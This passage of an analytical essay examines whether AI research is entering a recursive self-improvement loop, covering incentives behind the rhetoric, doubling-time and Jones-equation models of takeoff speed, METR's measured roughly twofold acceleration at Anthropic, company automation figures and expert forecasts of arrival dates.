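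Patel's reply weakens the argument from the first three links of the chain. If an AI can use a score to check whether an experiment worked, it could speed up progress without automating every part of a researcher's job. But it can't use the score to decide which idea to try after the first six have failed, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did badly at this. The disagreement is mostly about how much of AI research consists of improving known scores, and Kirgis and colleagues write that they don't know. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this kind of work to speed up narrow progress, such as making models more efficient, but not to produce an explosion.

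### Who gains from the language

Some critics think the dramatic words persist because they make money. APPSO's article in Huxiu gives the commercial argument in most detail. Leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown and outside inspections. APPSO pointed out that these companies can afford big safety teams and audits while small firms and open-source developers can't, so strict rules would protect their lead. The companies also say that the world needs stronger AI to defend against dangerous AI, which gives them a reason to raise more money and build larger data centers.

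The same article shows that companies can also profit from playing down the danger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the warnings a scam, and APPSO noted that limits on training would hurt sales of Nvidia's chips. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute Huang's dismissal as well as Anthropic's warnings. APPSO concedes that RSI isn't baseless. The article shows that the companies have a motive, but not that they chose their words for that reason.

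The timing in November also looked convenient for Anthropic. Salvaggio noted that the company was due to go public that week at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, less than two weeks after METR's assessment and days after Patel's essay. Investors would probably pay more for a company whose progress is speeding up. But METR had started its work in August, and the term "recursive self-improvement" was already spreading in the press well before the listing.

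The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are a more specific reason for caution. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help competitors. That explanation is plausible, but the redactions leave prospective investors unable to check much of the evidence behind a favorable estimate.

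In *Hyster-AI*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) accuses worried people of panic rather than greed. Higgins calls them "doomers", defined as people who worry about AI "past the point of rational fear". The definition assumes what Higgins needs to prove, because whether a fear is rational depends on how likely the danger is. Higgins grants that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is concerning "on the face of it", but describes it as AI improving itself "at an exponential rate", although RSI can be slow. The essay is good evidence that the language annoys some readers, but its accusation of panic is not evidence about how fast AI will improve.

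People outside the companies use these words too. Good wrote of an intelligence explosion decades before any of these companies existed, and university researchers such as Hinton and Bengio put their names to the September 2026 paper about one. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence will come as quickly as its believers expect, but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans. He points out that many well-informed people outside the companies agree with them, and that the best skeptical arguments are only about the speed and scale of the change.

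Academics can also overstate what their systems do, even though universities have no stock market listing, because a fashionable label can help a paper get noticed. Of the 114 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 90 describe their own systems as RSI. Only 22% of those 90 audited two or more reruns of the full loop, so few did much to show that their results were repeatable.

A motive to exaggerate should make people trust a statement less, but it isn't evidence that the statement is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is close to recursive self-improvement. If the company would announce this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it wasn't, hearing the announcement should raise their estimate to about 63%. If the company would announce it 80% of the time either way because doing so helps the share price, the estimate should stay at 30%.

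## How fast a self-improvement loop could run

The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how long the AI's capability takes to double the first time and on *r*, the length of each doubling relative to the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is one half, all the later doublings fit within the next 12 months, for a total of 24. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is more than 1, progress slows down.

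| *r* | Time for ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) | All doublings fit within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Just under 24 months | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 54 months | 60 months |
| 1 | 10 years | No limit |
| 1.25 | 33 years | No limit |
| 0.5, but no doubling takes less than a month | 28.5 months | No limit |

In the first row, the tenth doubling takes about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. The last row starts the same way, but from the fifth doubling on, each one takes a month. After 24 months the AI is 32 times as capable as at the start, and its capability then grows 4,096-fold every year. That is still extremely fast, but the 24-month limit no longer applies, and the AI makes only slightly more progress each day than the day before.

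Popular definitions of "intelligence explosion" rarely distinguish these cases, and a loose one could cover all five. GovAI's definition, years of AI progress compressed into months or less, excludes the rows where *r* is 1 or more. It includes the last row, because each month eventually brings as much progress as the whole first year did.

### Whether each improvement makes the next one quicker

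Better AI can do more research, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, modeled which effect would be stronger if AI did all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They compared how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the research effort behind it has been growing, measured by the number of human researchers.

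Suppose software becomes twice as efficient every year, while the number of researchers doubles every 18 months. One doubling of research effort then brings one and a half doublings of efficiency, so the returns to research are 1.5. If AI does the research, more efficient software also means more AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of effort then leads to more than one further doubling, and progress speeds up. If the returns were below 1, progress would slow down. Eth and Davidson concluded that the returns are probably above 1. They also call this ratio *r*, but acceleration requires their *r* to be above 1 and the *r* in the table to be below 1.

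An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 shows how the two are related. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it to describe AI research:

rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and the exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. When AI supplies all the labor on a fixed number of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson's ratio is λ/β.

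For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.6 and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take 56 months. Since λ can't exceed 1 and β is always above zero, each doubling takes more than half as long as the last, so the first row of the table is faster than this equation allows.

The takeoff can still be short if the first doubling is short. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If those automated researchers cut the first doubling from 12 months to one, the same ten doublings would take less than five months. This fits their conclusion that such systems could create dramatically more advanced AI "within months".

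They discuss a weakness in their estimate of the returns. Researchers' computing power was also growing during the years the estimate covers, and some of the improvement in software may have depended on it. With a fixed number of chips, the same effort might bring less progress. They think more efficient experiments could plausibly get around the shortage. Ord adds that the model is about efficiency rather than intelligence, so strictly speaking it describes a "labour explosion". Because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, Ord considers the model something of a lower bound.

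### Why the length of a round matters

When λ is larger than β, Jones's equation gives infinite efficiency on a particular date. Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts this story and notes that the model in the September 2026 paper by Chan, Hinton, Bengio and others can also reach infinity. They treat this as the point where their model stops working, not as a prediction. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to be real.

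Ord also found that the infinity comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in rounds: someone designs a change, tests it, trains a new system and puts it to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Growth can reach a vertical line on the graph only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
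- The gains from those rounds add up without limit.

Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on shrink toward zero, but too slowly. The first ten take 2.9 years, the first thousand take 7.5, and the total grows without limit. Even if each round multiplied capability by an enormous and rising factor, the curve would never become vertical. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, their total never exceeds two years, and adding the same small amount of capability each round is enough to make the curve vertical.

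The second sequence resembles one that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the AI would then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and computer speed would become infinite after four years. But Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself changes.

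Ord therefore describes an explosion in stages. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a much faster exponential, and finally it levels off as the AI approaches some limit. The last row of the table roughly follows this pattern, but without the final plateau.

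If each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, an AI's capability can't become infinite in a finite time, but its growth can still accelerate because the gain from each round can increase. An AI that improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would grow faster than any exponential. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since progress could later slow down or speed up. A steady speedup could also be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times as fast and no faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

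### What an overnight jump would require

Suppose an AI has to double its capability ten times to get from AGI to superintelligence, and has one twelve-hour night to do it. If each round of self-improvement doubles its capability, a round can take no more than 72 minutes on average, including the time to think of a change, run the experiments, train the new system and check that it works.

Eth and Davidson note that training each new generation could take months. To fit a three-month training run into 72 minutes, a company would have to make it 1,800 times as fast. It can't install many new chips in a night, so most of the speedup has to come from more efficient software. A company can use an efficiency gain to train the same model faster or to train a better one in the same time, but it can't fully do both. An 1,800-fold speedup takes almost eleven doublings of efficiency, more than the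 whole night was supposed to produce. Most of an intelligence explosion would therefore have to happen before the first 72-minute round began.

Experiments can also slow the loop, because a fixed number of chips limits how many can run at once, however many AI researchers are waiting for results. The researchers could run smaller tests, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

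A single training run could also produce a very large gain. Suppose AI research is running at twelve times its old pace and a company trains a new model every three months. Each model would then contain three years of progress at the old pace. Outsiders would see a big jump on the day of the release, although the work took three months and the staff could have tested earlier versions. But for an AI to cross the whole distance in one night, either the distance would have to be short or the AI would have to improve much further without retraining than Ord expects.

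### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about current speed is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

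METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

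When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent acceleration look greater than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

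The public can check only part of METR's analysis, because Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is one of the most important findings for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis behind this finding was redacted. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

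Bot Mutiny lists other problems that METR disclosed. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. Its models now do so well on some tests that the scores have little room to rise.

Outsiders who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that they could have seen a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. That explanation is hard to defend once unreleased models are counted. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate was higher than some well-informed people had predicted.

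AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This is a fair summary, though it omits that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks. The reported speedup is far from an explosion. At 1.9 times the old pace, progress that used to take a year takes a little over six months. Making that progress in one month would require twelve times the old pace. A single speedup also doesn't show what *r* is, because the new pace might hold steady, keep rising or fall back.

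### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Models get better partly because companies use more computing to train them, and that part hasn't sped up. Researchers must therefore be finding improvements more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's result.

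Finding those improvements takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter about equally, doubling the pace of discovery without extra computing takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allowed for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up and arrived at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold. Tenfold also falls between Redwood Research's earlier guess that a fivefold speedup would be enough and the 40-fold speedup it attributed to Anthropic.

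Cotra compares this to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. That is much better than giving every researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get as much done as one person working ten times as fast.

By the same arithmetic, an explosion that made overall progress twelve times as fast, while computing for training grew at its old rate, would require researchers to find improvements about 17 to 23 times as fast. That would mean speeding up labor roughly 300 to 530 times, and more as ideas get harder to find. A tenfold speedup is far short of that. GovAI thinks automation could add millions of AI researchers to a field of thousands, which would be around a thousandfold increase, but many of them would duplicate one another's work. A takeoff measured in months therefore seems possible under this simple model, though it would take far more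 AI labor than companies have now.

Cotra thinks the speedup could compound, and the essay's subtitle says that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has made progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, but Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

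### What the companies report

The companies' own figures show that they are quickly handing work over to AI. GovAI reports that AI's share of Anthropic's research and development rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. By September, OpenAI's systems were routinely completing tasks that would take its staff days. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August.

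Readers can easily extrapolate too much from such numbers. Going from 1% to 26% in five months means doubling almost every month. If that had continued, AI would have been doing all of Anthropic's research by mid-October, but METR was still at Anthropic then and did not find this. If the figure instead rose by five percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in about November 2027. Lifland and colleagues also get late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures. Either way, the last tasks may be much harder to hand over to AI than the first.

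OpenAI's spending figures measure research inputs, not results. Kwa and several commenters on LessWrong discussed a similar issue with Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. If AI made coding instant but didn't help with other work, an engineer who spends half the day coding could write at most twice as much useful code, by arithmetic like Kapoor and Narayanan's. An eightfold rise would mean either that AI is also speeding up the other work or that much of the extra code is less valuable. One commenter favored something like the second explanation, arguing that people can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

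### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Naam thinks the evidence points against an intelligence explosion anytime soon. In September 2026, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

A self-improvement loop is roughly like a nuclear chain reaction in that it sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If each improvement leads to further improvements a fifth as large, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 and so on, which adds up to 1.25. If they are a tenth as large, the total is about 1.11. The loop helps in both cases, but it dies out unless something from outside, such as more chips or more people, keeps it going.

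Naam argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their current pace. Eth and Davidson's estimate suggests progress could speed up instead, but it is for a future in which AI does all the research. Naam is skeptical even about fully autonomous AI, but his estimate relies on data from a time when people still do most of the work. The loop could get much stronger as AI takes over the rest.

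Naam also argued that the data showed no runaway acceleration. METR's result six weeks later showed more acceleration than most people could see in September, but it doesn't contradict him, because a doubled pace isn't a runaway one. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he might be doing so too, and that the field needs better data. His estimate is a serious reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun, but a weaker reason to think one won't begin.

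### Arrival dates and takeoff lengths

The AI Futures Project's model uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It also accounts for partial automation speeding up research before that point. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions because they are unsure about most of the inputs.

METR's report surprised the forecasters. They calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. When they kept only the runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Runs that also matched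 a smaller speedup in May gave dates later than February, because AI's contribution grew less steeply in those runs. The forecasters haven't worked out why their model was wrong, so there is good reason not to rely on any one of these dates.

The forecasters' summary gives no new takeoff length, but it does give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. In every scenario that contributes to that chance, the superhuman researcher also arrives between November 2026 and the end of 2027, so the two milestones are less than fourteen months apart. That limit covers only part of the distance to superintelligence and doesn't apply to scenarios in which progress takes longer.

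On 27 November, Kokotajlo discussed these questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they agreed more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

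Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. If it can, he thinks the result might be something like ten years of progress in six months, or twenty times the normal pace, but he considers this unlikely in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will completely automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot afterward, and weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear fairly quickly.

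| Forecast | Arrival date | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Less than 14 months from there to AI that beats top experts, if both come before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in the debate | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not | Less than a year, since he also expects superintelligence in 2027 |
| Erdil, in the debate | Full automation in 2040 (median) | If a software explosion happens, perhaps ten years of progress in six months |
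| Eth and Davidson | None | Dramatically better AI within months of full automation |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a little under 50% | "Quickly" |

Erdil's median date is thirteen years after Kokotajlo's, but both expect an explosion to take months if it happens. Erdil mostly doubts that a fast takeoff will start soon. None of these forecasts gives one night as the expected length, although Mowshowitz's "quickly" does not rule it out.

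### What surveys add

A survey could show whether experts outside this small circle agree. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked about a threefold acceleration, in which each year would bring as much progress as the three years from just before ChatGPT to GPT-5. It also asked whether that pace would have extreme effects, such as world energy use halving or doubling in one year, or a higher chance of catastrophe. The question is unusually clear because it specifies a pace and doesn't depend on a definition of AGI.

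Forecasters answered the survey by August 2025, before the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic. METR has since said it would not be surprised by a pace as high as three times normal, though only for one company and for well-specified tasks. No later survey seems to have asked experts directly how likely an intelligence explosion is or how long it would take.

The forecasts from November 2026 are also less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and Cotra's essay is about the same report. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. If METR overestimated the acceleration, most of these forecasts would be too early for the same reason.
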